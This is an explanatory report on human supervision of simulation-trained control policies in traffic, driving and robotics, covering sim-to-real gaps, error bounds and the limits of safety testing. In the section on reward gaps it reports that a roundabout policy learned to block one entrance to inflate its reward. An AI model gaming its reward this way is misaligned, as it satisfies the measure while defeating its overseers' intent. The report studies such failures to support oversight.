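# Human Supervision of Simulation-Trained Control Policies in Safety-Critical Systems

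## What does it mean to supervise a learned controller?

A control policy is the rule that determines a machine's next action from what it senses. Engineers used to write such rules by hand. For some drones, walking robots and road systems, they now train a neural network to supply the rule, mostly in a computer simulation of the machine and its surroundings. The simulation-trained policy then runs real equipment, where its mistakes can hurt people. Human supervision means a person watches the policy and corrects, overrides or stops it when necessary. Many of the best-documented cases come from driverless cars and older kinds of automation, where the same basic ideas apply whether or not the controller was trained in simulation.

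### The feedback loop

A thermostat is a simple example of automatic control. It repeatedly measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and switches the heating on or off. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because each action changes the next measurement and so the next action. A boiler on a timer has no feedback loop. It burns for a fixed time however warm the room is. Even with feedback, a room with a thermostat usually overshoots the set temperature a little, because the radiators stay hot after the boiler shuts off.

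The thermostat's rule fits in a sentence, and anyone who reads it can work out what the device will do at 17 degrees. A learned controller runs the same kind of loop, but with a trained policy in place of the written rule. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report using a simulation-trained policy to control 67 overhead speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville. For each sign, the policy takes in the speed of the traffic and how densely it fills the road, at that sign and the next one upstream, plus the limit intended for the next sign downstream. It then selects a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. It repeats this every 30 seconds, and the traffic may have changed in response to the previous limit.

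Like the thermostat, a learned controller senses, decides, acts and then senses again. But its decision rule consists of the numerical weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell from those weights what a sign will show in a traffic jam unlike any in training. So a supervisor has to judge the controller mostly by its behaviour.

### Learning by trial and error

The usual way to train such a policy is reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy receives a description of the situation (the state) and selects an action. The simulator then returns a new state and a numerical score for the result, called the reward. For the Nashville signs, the reward penalises high limits in congested traffic, favours limits that fall in steps ahead of a jam, and favours higher limits when the road is clear. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which is the average of the sum r₀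 + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the many ways events might unfold, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps ahead has about a third of the weight of an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and about nine tenths when γ = 0.99.

Two features of this procedure matter to a supervisor. First, anything the designers left out of the reward has no direct influence on what the policy learns. Second, real sensors seldom reveal the whole state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) therefore describes, in its formal model, a policy that has to act on an estimate that it updates from past observations and actions. The supervisor may see things that the policy's sensors miss, or miss things that they detect.

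Learning a stable walking gait by trial and error typically takes tens of millions of interactions, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). On a physical robot, that would mean months of continuous running, with mechanical wear, dangerous failures and a person standing by to reset the machine. A single speed-limit sign that made one choice every 30 seconds would need more than nine years to make ten million choices, and its early choices would be close to random. Simulators run faster than real time, and modern ones can run thousands of simulated robots at once on graphics processors. They also let engineers stage rare emergencies repeatedly without hurting anyone. However, no simulator copies the world exactly, and a policy that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors can be dangerous outside it.

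### The supervisor's work

A system is safety-critical if its misbehaviour can injure people or do serious damage. SAE International, an engineering society whose definitions are standard in automated driving, distinguishes losses from hazards. A loss is an unplanned event that causes injury or property damage. A hazard is a state of the system that may lead to a loss if outside circumstances are bad enough. For example, a car that follows another too closely is in a hazardous state even before any collision. To prevent a loss, a supervisor has to act between the start of the hazard and the loss itself.

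Researchers have studied human supervision of automated processes since at least the 1970s, under the name "supervisory control". Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as work in which a person initiates, monitors and adjusts processes that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, later split the job into six functions in *Automation*: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience.

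Much of that takes place before or after an emergency. During one, the supervisor must watch the system, notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and act. These steps correspond roughly to the four classes of function that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed as candidates for automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. Engineers can automate some steps and leave others to a person. They can also automate part of a step, as when an alarm helps the supervisor notice a problem.

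Supervision prevents harm only if all four steps finish before the harm occurs. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 miles per hour, or about 31 metres per second, when its policy begins to steer towards a barrier 100 metres ahead. Suppose also, for illustration, that the supervisor takes two seconds to notice, one to decide and one to grip the wheel and turn it. At that speed, a car covers about 125 metres in four seconds, so it would hit the barrier before the supervisor finished turning the wheel, even though no single step was especially slow. If the supervisor looks at a screen only once a minute, the response could start up to a minute later.

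Supervisors need more than speed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to carry the action out. Someone who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so provides an illusion of control. They rank handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as the least demanding form of supervision. Error detection is harder because the person must identify inadequate behaviour and judge whether to override it. The most demanding standard is for the person to correct the system's errors and leave its good decisions alone, so that the two together do better than either would separately.

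### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the system waits for that person's approval or answer before it acts, as with a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can override it. For example, an operator who monitors a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong is on the loop. People are out of the loop if nobody can affect the action while it happens, as with automatic emergency braking, which is over before a person could correct it.

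These examples come from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The paper applies this test to a well-known scale of automation, on which a computer that acts only if a person approves sits one level below a computer that gives the person a limited time to veto. If the person doesn't respond, the first computer does not act and the second does. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, but the difference is large if the supervisor is distracted.

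The labels apply to particular decisions, so one car can combine all three arrangements. Nobody can supervise an emergency stop as it happens, but a person who adjusts the braking thresholds beforehand, and revises them after seeing how the car behaves, still exercises a kind of control. Baum and Laux point out that a person can also be in the loop without providing any oversight, for example by clicking "approve" on everything.

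*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the metaphor of a human in, on or next to a loop because it tells the reader little about who controls what. It traces the image to a diagram by Sheridan and colleagues in which a circuit of sensors and actuators extends to include a person. The objection seems stronger for software that sorts job applications than for physical controllers, which do contain such circuits. But *Humanwashing* also notes a second meaning of the metaphor that does cause trouble for physical controllers. When psychologists describe poor "out-of-the-loop" performance, they mostly mean that a person has lost track of what the automation is doing. The warehouse operator may have a working override button and still be out of the loop in this sense.

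### Ways to intervene

A takeover, in which the supervisor assumes direct control, is the most drastic intervention possible while the machine keeps moving. Cars at level 3 on SAE's scale of driving automation depend on takeovers. Such a car drives itself within its approved conditions, but Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, which reproduces the SAE text, explains that the car may not be able to handle every failure and that it then asks a person, who must be ready, to intervene. With a veto, the supervisor blocks only one action, such as a lane change the car has announced, and the policy keeps driving.

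With remote advice, a person at a distance answers a question or suggests a path, but the vehicle still drives itself. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. The remote adviser is in the loop for as long as the car waits, so a slow answer also holds up the traffic behind it.

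Shutdown takes the policy out of service. As the same blackout continued, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. The cars still had to find places to park to carry out this order.

### When stopping is not safe

A fallback is the simpler behaviour or safe state to which a system switches when its policy can no longer be trusted. A thermostat's fallback is easy to provide because a house can usually go without heating for an hour. The corresponding term for road vehicles is the minimal risk condition, which the British standards body BSI defines in *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue.

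But where the car stops matters. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed distinguishing the state that an automated system can reach from the state that it ought to reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both states may be a stop in the lane with the hazard lights on. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may have to stop in the lane because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That stop still counts as a failure, because the car and the road would have allowed a safer one. Under this proposal, the human driver must reach the better state at level 3, and the automated system must do so at level 4, where the car has no human fallback.

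A stationary car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) described Waymo cars standing at blocked intersections during the San Francisco blackout, with reports that some had obstructed emergency vehicles. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reported that Waymo cars that had run out of charge blocked traffic in the same city over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. Leong's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (2026) reported that US regulators pressed developers that same month over driverless cars that impede emergency services.

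An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so if a supervisor disconnects its policy, a pilot or a simpler autopilot has to fly it until it lands, which may take many minutes. The fallback is then itself a control task. The last of the four steps starts when the supervisor disconnects the policy and ends only when the machine is safe.

### The claim and the counter-claim

The main claim to examine is that simulation-trained policies need close human supervision after release. The case for it starts from the simulator's limits. Engineers cannot rehearse a situation they did not foresee, while a person can bring knowledge that neither the simulator nor the reward contained. Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems in general, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

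The counter-claim is that people are poor at this task and that automatic safeguards do it better. Automation tends to leave supervisors to handle the hardest situations with little practice, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". The US Federal Aviation Administration's design guidance, *Automation*, warns that a user's awareness of the state of a system "cannot be sustained passively". Software can perform routine checks without anyone having to watch. In Nashville, a filter checks every decision and removes any speed limit more than 10 miles per hour above the limit intended for the next sign downstream.

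But that filter can only enforce limits that somebody thought to write down. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how often policies fail in ways those limits don't cover, and on whether a person would notice those failures in time to act.

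## Why does a policy that works in simulation fail in the world?

Many of the failures that written limits miss begin in the simulator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ is the policy's score in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in the real system. A policy that completes 98% of its trips in simulation and 90% on the road has a gap of 8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues write mainly about agents built on language models, but they take their framework from robotics. It traces the gap to four parts of the control loop: observations, actions, transitions and rewards.

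### Four places where the simulator can be wrong

An observation gap means that the policy senses something different from what it sensed in training. A simulator can supply the exact position and speed of every car, but real cameras and radars give a partial, noisy and slightly late picture, and a parked van may hide a cyclist. *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) describes how a small map error, in which the simulated road layout differs slightly from the real one, could place a vehicle on the wrong stretch of road and make a traffic light change too early.

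An action gap occurs when the machine does not carry out a command the way the simulator assumed. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that switches the circuit breakers in a power grid. Real breakers take time to open and close. If the simulator left out those delays, the policy may toggle several breakers in quick succession and cause a short circuit, which could start a fire or black out the whole system.

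Transitions are the steps from one state of the system to the next, and a simulator with inaccurate physics gets them wrong. A car braking from 20 metres per second needs about 26 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction between tyre and road is 0.8, and about 51 metres if it is 0.4. A policy trained only on the first surface would start braking about 25 metres too late on the second.

The reward gap is the difference between what the simulator rewards and what people want. Jang and colleagues trained two automated cars to smooth traffic at a roundabout with two entrances, and rewarded them for the speed of all the vehicles in the simulation. Without extra penalties, the policy learned to block one entrance. Cars waiting to enter the simulation had no recorded speed, so they did not lower the score, while traffic from the other entrance sped through. The researchers could add penalties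 for stopping and crawling because the blocking was easy to see, but some flaws in a reward will be harder to notice.

These categories overlap. A delay in the brakes, for example, could count as an action gap or a transition gap. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a simulator before trusting a policy trained in it.

### How small errors add up

A simulator can be very accurate at each step and still mislead over a long run. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. It compares the value of one policy (its expected discounted return) in two worlds that differ only in their transitions. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and R. Suppose also that, in every state, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most d in total variation, which means that no event is more than d more likely in one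 world than in the other. Then

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ γdR / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor.

If the real system moves to a worse state than the simulated one, the policy loses at most the value of a perfect future, R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). This happens with probability at most d, and the loss starts one step later, so a mismatch at one step reduces the expected return by at most γdR/(1 − γ). The same mismatch can recur at every later step, and summing the discounted losses divides this bound by (1 − γ) again, giving γdR/(1 − γ)².

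With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and d = 0.001, the best possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the two values can differ by up to 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. An error of a tenth of a percentage point per step may therefore remove almost a tenth of the best possible value. If d is 0.01, the bound rises to 99, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the formula's bound is too high because it allows the difference in probability between the simulation and the real world to exceed 100%. Their corrected bound is 9.0 for d = 0.001 and about 50 for d = 0.01. They also prove that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from better ways of building simulators, since better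 analysis of the gap won't help much.

Lobel and Parr prove their bound by comparing two worlds. In one, the system earns the full reward forever, while in the other it has a small chance at every step of falling into a state that earns nothing and that it can never leave. For a given limit on simulator error, the worst error is therefore to leave out a small chance of permanent failure.

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. The probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A speed-limit sign that acts every 30 seconds takes a little over eight hours to complete 1,000 steps, and a walking robot that acts 50 times a second takes 20 seconds. Yet the expected score falls by only 9%, because discounting with γ = 0.99 gives distant events almost no weight. A failure at step 1,000 lowers the score by about 0.004 out of 100. Engineers who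 compare policies by discounted return could easily overlook a fault that would cause a failure on most working days.

The lemma compares a single policy in two worlds, but engineers usually want to know how much they lose by deploying the policy that was best in the simulator instead of the one that would have been best in reality. Lobel and Parr show that this loss can be twice as large. The bound d also has to hold in every state, including those the real system has never visited, so in practice nobody can measure it.

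### Why training finds the errors

The lemma limits the gap between simulated and real performance for every policy. An arbitrary policy's gap might be far below that limit, because some of the simulator's errors would raise its score and others would lower it. But training keeps whatever raises the simulated score, whether the improvement comes from skill or from a flaw in the simulated physics.

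Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. Imagine many versions of a simulator, each with its own friction, masses and delays. Let J(θ) be the expected score of the policy with network weights θ over all the versions, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average score over the n versions used in training. The bias is

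b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where each maximum is over all possible policies. It can't be negative, because the best score in the sample is always at least as high as the sample score of the truly best policy, and that policy's sample score is right on average. So the errors do not need to lean in any direction. Even if they are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the winner's score will tend to be too high.

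Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and each receives a score equal to its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. The gap is about 1.5 with 10 policies and 3.9 with 10,000, so comparing more policies inflates the best score more. Scoring the winner again with fresh errors would remove this inflation on average. But if the errors are built into the simulator's physics, running the policy again in the same simulator would repeat them.

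Unlike this case, real training adjusts one network step by step, and similar policies have similar errors, so the 2.5 is an illustration, not an estimate for any actual robot. Muratore and colleagues warn that the exploited errors can lead to behaviour that damages the machine. To counter this, they train on many randomly varied simulators, which shrinks the bias as n grows, and stop only when their estimate of the remaining overfitting is small enough. The resulting policies balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart in the laboratory without any training on the real equipment.

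### Measured gaps

Few researchers have measured the gap between simulated and real-world performance by running the same policies in both settings. Zhou and colleagues did so with the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Mistakes in the game injure nobody, and the equipment, excluding computers, costs less than $400.

Three policies trained with the same standard algorithm for ten million steps each. The first used the usual simulator, which supplies a perfect image of the screen and pauses the game until the policy chooses a move. The second received the image through a camera, but the game still paused for each move. The third played in real time, with the game running on a separate computer. It received the image through a camera and sent its moves through an emulated keyboard. Each key press lasted 116 milliseconds, the average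 for human typists.

The scores below come from 100 test games per row, excluding the best and worst quarters. Random play scores 0 and an average human player scores 1.

| Where the policy trained | Where it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Simulator | 11.6 |
| Simulator | Camera, game waits | 0.006 |
| Simulator | Camera and keyboard, real time | 0.02 |
| Camera, game waits | Same set-up | 0.65 |
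| Camera, game waits | Same set-up, image shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 |
| Camera and keyboard, real time | Same set-up | 0.49 |
| Camera and keyboard, real time | Same set-up, image shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 |

The simulation-trained policy performed far better than a person in simulation but barely better than chance on the hardware. The camera alone caused this drop, even without any delay in the controls. Policies trained on the hardware reached about half to two thirds of the human score, so the task was feasible there. However, they were just as brittle, and a five-pixel shift in the camera image left them almost unable to do the task.

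Zhou and colleagues compared the camera image with the original and found modest blurring, distortion and loss of brightness, none of which would stop a person from playing. A supervisor watching the camera feed would therefore have no reason to expect trouble until the policy began to play badly.

The size of the drop does not carry over to cars or power plants. The experiment covered one game, with one policy per set-up, and the researchers did nothing to prepare the simulation-trained policy for a camera. A policy trained in a carefully varied simulator, for a vehicle with several kinds of sensor, would probably lose much less performance. The simulator was much faster, however, taking 0.3 days to run ten million steps, compared with 19 days on the full hardware.

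Jang and colleagues had run an earlier test with physical vehicles in a 1:25 scale model city. Two groups of cars, one of four and one of three, approached the roundabout from different entrances, and a simulation-trained policy drove the leading car of each group. The researchers trained one version of the policy normally and another with random noise added to everything it observed and to every acceleration it chose.

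The versions trained with and without noise earned almost identical rewards in simulation. On the model roads, the version trained without noise mistimed its approach and caused collisions, some of which grew into pile-ups. The version trained with noise held one group back so that the other could merge, as it had in simulation, and did not drive dangerously. Compared with ordinary simulated drivers in every car, it cut the average travel time by about 5% and the longest by 22%.

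The simulated rewards did not show which version was safer. Average travel time on the model roads did not reveal the problem either, because it was 15.68 seconds for the version that crashed and 15.71 for the ordinary drivers. The test was small, with three trials of each policy and a single run of the ordinary drivers, and the cars always started from the same positions. It is good evidence that policies with equal scores in simulation can behave very differently outside it, but weaker evidence for the exact benefit of noise. Full-sized systems have gaps too, including a mismatch between the Nashville speed-limit signs and real traffic, which is discussed later.

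### Randomising the simulator and measuring the machine

The added noise in the model city is a simple form of domain randomisation, the main remedy for the problems above. Engineers vary the simulator between training runs, so one run might have a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a brake delay of 50 milliseconds, and the next might have 0.7 and 120 milliseconds. Exploiting any single flaw won't help in every version, so the policy has to find behaviour that works across the range. Another method is system identification, in which engineers measure the real machine and adjust the simulator until the two respond alike. The methods combine well because engineers can use the measurements to decide where to centre the random variation.

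Some theory supports randomisation. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) compares a policy trained on random simulators with the best possible policy for the real system. It proves that, if the family of simulators is finite or varies smoothly enough, the trained policy's average loss per step relative to the best policy shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

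But this result is about policies that can use their memory of past events. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that a policy without memory has a limit that training cannot remove. Suppose a dry road and an icy road look the same to a car's sensors, but each calls for a different action, which is better than the other by a margin of δ. Any policy that decides from the current state alone must lose at least δ/2 on one of the two roads. A policy with memory can infer the ice from how the car responded when it last braked, but until it has that evidence, the car may be driving in a way that is wrong for the road.

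The benefits of domain randomisation also depend on which quantities engineers vary and how widely. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) found that this choice strongly affects real-world performance. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) tested policies on real robot arms. The performance of those trained with uniform randomisation was hard to predict, while those trained mainly on the more informative settings did as well or better and were more consistent. Varying everything as widely as possible can make training unstable, and policies built for the worst case tend to be so cautious that they do their job badly.

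One way to choose the ranges is to test policies on the real machine. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and Peters (2020) run each trained policy on the real system and use its score to adjust the random variation for the next round of training. They note that this can go wrong if the policy doesn't disturb the system enough to reveal how it behaves. For example, a car that always brakes gently provides little information about its grip in an emergency stop. This is a serious weakness for safety-critical systems, because engineers are especially reluctant to create the conditions that matter most.

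Randomisation also covers only the kinds of variation that its designers thought of. Engineers who foresaw a loose camera mount could have shifted the training images at random, so that training included movements of five pixels. If they had thought only of lighting and varied the brightness, the policy might still have failed.

In a recent study, Han and Feng trained policies to keep a safety cost below a set limit, then tested them in 64 new environments, some well outside the training conditions. In a task where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting hazards, domain randomisation kept the cost at 9.6 in training, just under the limit of 10. In the new environments the cost rose to 35.9, worse than the 29.6 of a policy trained without randomisation. Domain randomisation did better in a driving task with a limit of 20, where the cost rose from 15.4 in training to 21.6 in the new environments,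 compared with 31.0 without randomisation.

Han and Feng's own method stayed within both limits, at 8.9 and 16.8. It starts cautiously, estimates the new conditions from recent experience and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. But the tests also simulated deployment, so every unfamiliar condition was an unusual setting of a known simulator. Their safety guarantee also assumes that the real environment falls within the range of the randomised ones, and that is the assumption in doubt.

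Still, the limit is a little less strict than it sounds. Jang and colleagues added noise that did not model any particular fault, and they suggest that their policy handled the real cars' unmodelled friction, mass and delays because it treated them as more of that noise. This is plausible for small errors that push in varying directions, but much less so for a road layout the simulator never contained or a sensor that reports a steady wrong value, since neither resembles random noise.

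### Change after release

Even if the simulation matched the world perfectly on the day of release, the match would not last. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) criticise the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it and deploying it in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems. They list four ways in which the world comes to differ from the one the policy was trained for.

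- The policy's own actions change its surroundings. If speed-limit signs often slow traffic for no visible reason, drivers may start to ignore them.
- The system itself changes through wear, ageing parts or the seasons. An industrial arm that repeats one task appears to face a constant world, but its joints degrade and its accuracy drifts.
- People change their goals, as when a regulator sets a new safety limit.
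- New situations appear that were never part of training, such as a power cut that darkens the traffic signals of a city.

Researchers tested the effect of wear on a simulated pendulum. The policy had to swing a rod upright and hold it there by turning its hinge, while friction in the hinge slowly rose as if it were rusting. One policy kept learning throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers froze a copy of it and ran the copy without further learning. Without rust, the frozen copies eventually performed as well as the original. With rust, their performance declined because they had not learned to apply enough force, while the original kept the rod close to upright. This pattern held across 30 runs. The pendulum is a toy problem with a steady form of wear, and the researchers acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the difference, but the experiment shows that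 regular retraining can fail if the machine changes faster than the schedule allows for.

Behdin and colleagues conclude that a deployed policy should keep learning as long as it receives a trustworthy reward signal. Their successful examples are a program that suggests code to programmers and the system that matches Lyft drivers with passengers. In both, a bad decision leads to an ignored suggestion or a longer wait. Cars and power plants are harder cases because serious accidents are too rare to provide much of a learning signal, and a failing sensor can corrupt both that signal and the data the policy acts on.

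Behdin and colleagues discuss a safety objection to policies that keep learning. Engineers can test a fixed policy at length and record its weaknesses before release, but each update to a learning policy makes some of those tests out of date. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't a safe choice, because it either degrades or needs people to step in, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy for when the learner misbehaves. They are right about degradation, but they don't show that unsupervised updates would be safer than retraining under human control. For a machine that can kill people, retraining under human control seems the better default until there is evidence from comparable systems.

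Someone has to notice when a fixed policy's performance is slipping and order retraining, or check that a learning policy's latest update has not made it worse. An update may also suddenly make a supervisor's experience of how the machine behaves out of date. Gradual wear shows up in maintenance records, but a new situation may not, so the supervisor or a runtime monitor has to recognise it as unfamiliar while it is happening.

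## Can testing before release show that a policy is safe?

A supervisor would have far less to do if engineers could show, before release, that dangerous failures were too rare to worry about. The obvious method is to run the policy many times and count its failures. This works when failures are common, as when a warehouse robot drops one parcel in 50 and a few hundred trials are enough to reveal it. But the worst failures of a car or an aircraft may be millions of miles or hours apart. Months of testing will probably include none of them, and engineers then have to decide how much the absence of failures shows about the policy's safety.

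### The rule of three

Suppose a policy has the same probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean record unlikely, so engineers can look for the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

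p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, by the statistical rule of three. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.3%, which is weak evidence of safety for a machine that will run thousands of times.

The bound means that a policy with a true failure rate above 3/n would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, because a thousand runs on the same dry road provide very little evidence about how the policy performs on ice.

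In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

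Even that is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes no failures. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and the mileage needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
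|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Lowering the standard of proof doesn't help enough, because even at 50% confidence, which car makers sometimes accept for components, the cars would have to drive about 64 million miles without a death. The benchmark also changes during the test, since the US death rate was higher in 1994, at 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

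However, a large fleet can drive enough miles to support claims about injury and crash rates. Test driving still cannot support claims about the death rate, which people usually care about most, and a company that reports few minor crashes has not shown that fatal crashes are rare.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Testers running a single unit would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years.

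Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why these standards are so strict. At a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser limit for each would be hard to justify.

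One possible shortcut is to predict a program's reliability from its debugging history. Engineers test the program until it fails, repair the fault and repeat, then fit a curve to the results to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In the first program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the experimenters removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

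Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so testers remove them first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

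The statistics in both papers apply equally to a learned policy, even though neither paper is about neural networks. The calculations don't depend on how the software works internally. If anything, a learned policy is harder to show safe, because engineers can't supplement its test results by reading its code, as they can with a conventional program.

### Why simulated miles are not enough

Limited computing power was a large part of the difficulty in 1993. A company can now simulate more than 275 million miles without putting anyone at risk. If no failures occur, the rule of three gives a low upper bound on the failure rate, but only for the simulator.

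Suppose a policy would cause two deaths per 100 million real miles, one in situations the simulator reproduces and the other in situations it doesn't contain. Even unlimited simulated driving could reveal only the first kind, so the estimated death rate would settle at half the true rate. As simulated miles accumulate, the confidence interval narrows but this error doesn't shrink, which makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. Testing a policy in the simulator that trained it can also overstate its safety, because the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's flaws.

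Simulation is still very useful for finding faults, though the absence of crashes is much harder to interpret than a crash. A crash in a realistic simulation gives engineers something to investigate, even if they don't know how often it would happen on the road.

### What an update does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most software reliability models assume every repair works, but that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this fault could make the program. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair.

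If miles driven by earlier versions don't count as evidence for a new one, frequent updates leave too few miles to show that any version is safe. The fleet of a hundred cars described above drives about 1.8 million miles a month. With monthly updates and no deaths, the upper bound on each version's death rate would be about 164 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate.

Some of the old test evidence still applies to a new version, since it usually resembles the previous one. A programmer who changes one module can argue that the others will behave as before. That argument is weaker for a retrained policy, because training may alter every weight in the network, and behaviour may change in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. Engineers can catch some of these changes by rerunning old tests, but they will miss changes in situations those tests don't cover.

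### Ways to get more from the evidence

One reply is that engineers should settle for more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that they can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that merely following a software standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't demonstrate the reliability avionics need, but asks whether the software itself has to be that reliable. Strigini (2025) observes that when a claim looks outlandish once its argument is written out, there may be a more modest version that evidence could support.

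Engineers can also test dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles. A policy would have to drive 300 million miles on the road to encounter 3,000 of these cut-ins, but engineers can stage all 3,000 on a test track or in a simulator. If the policy handles every one, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of such cut-ins, or less than once per 100 million miles.

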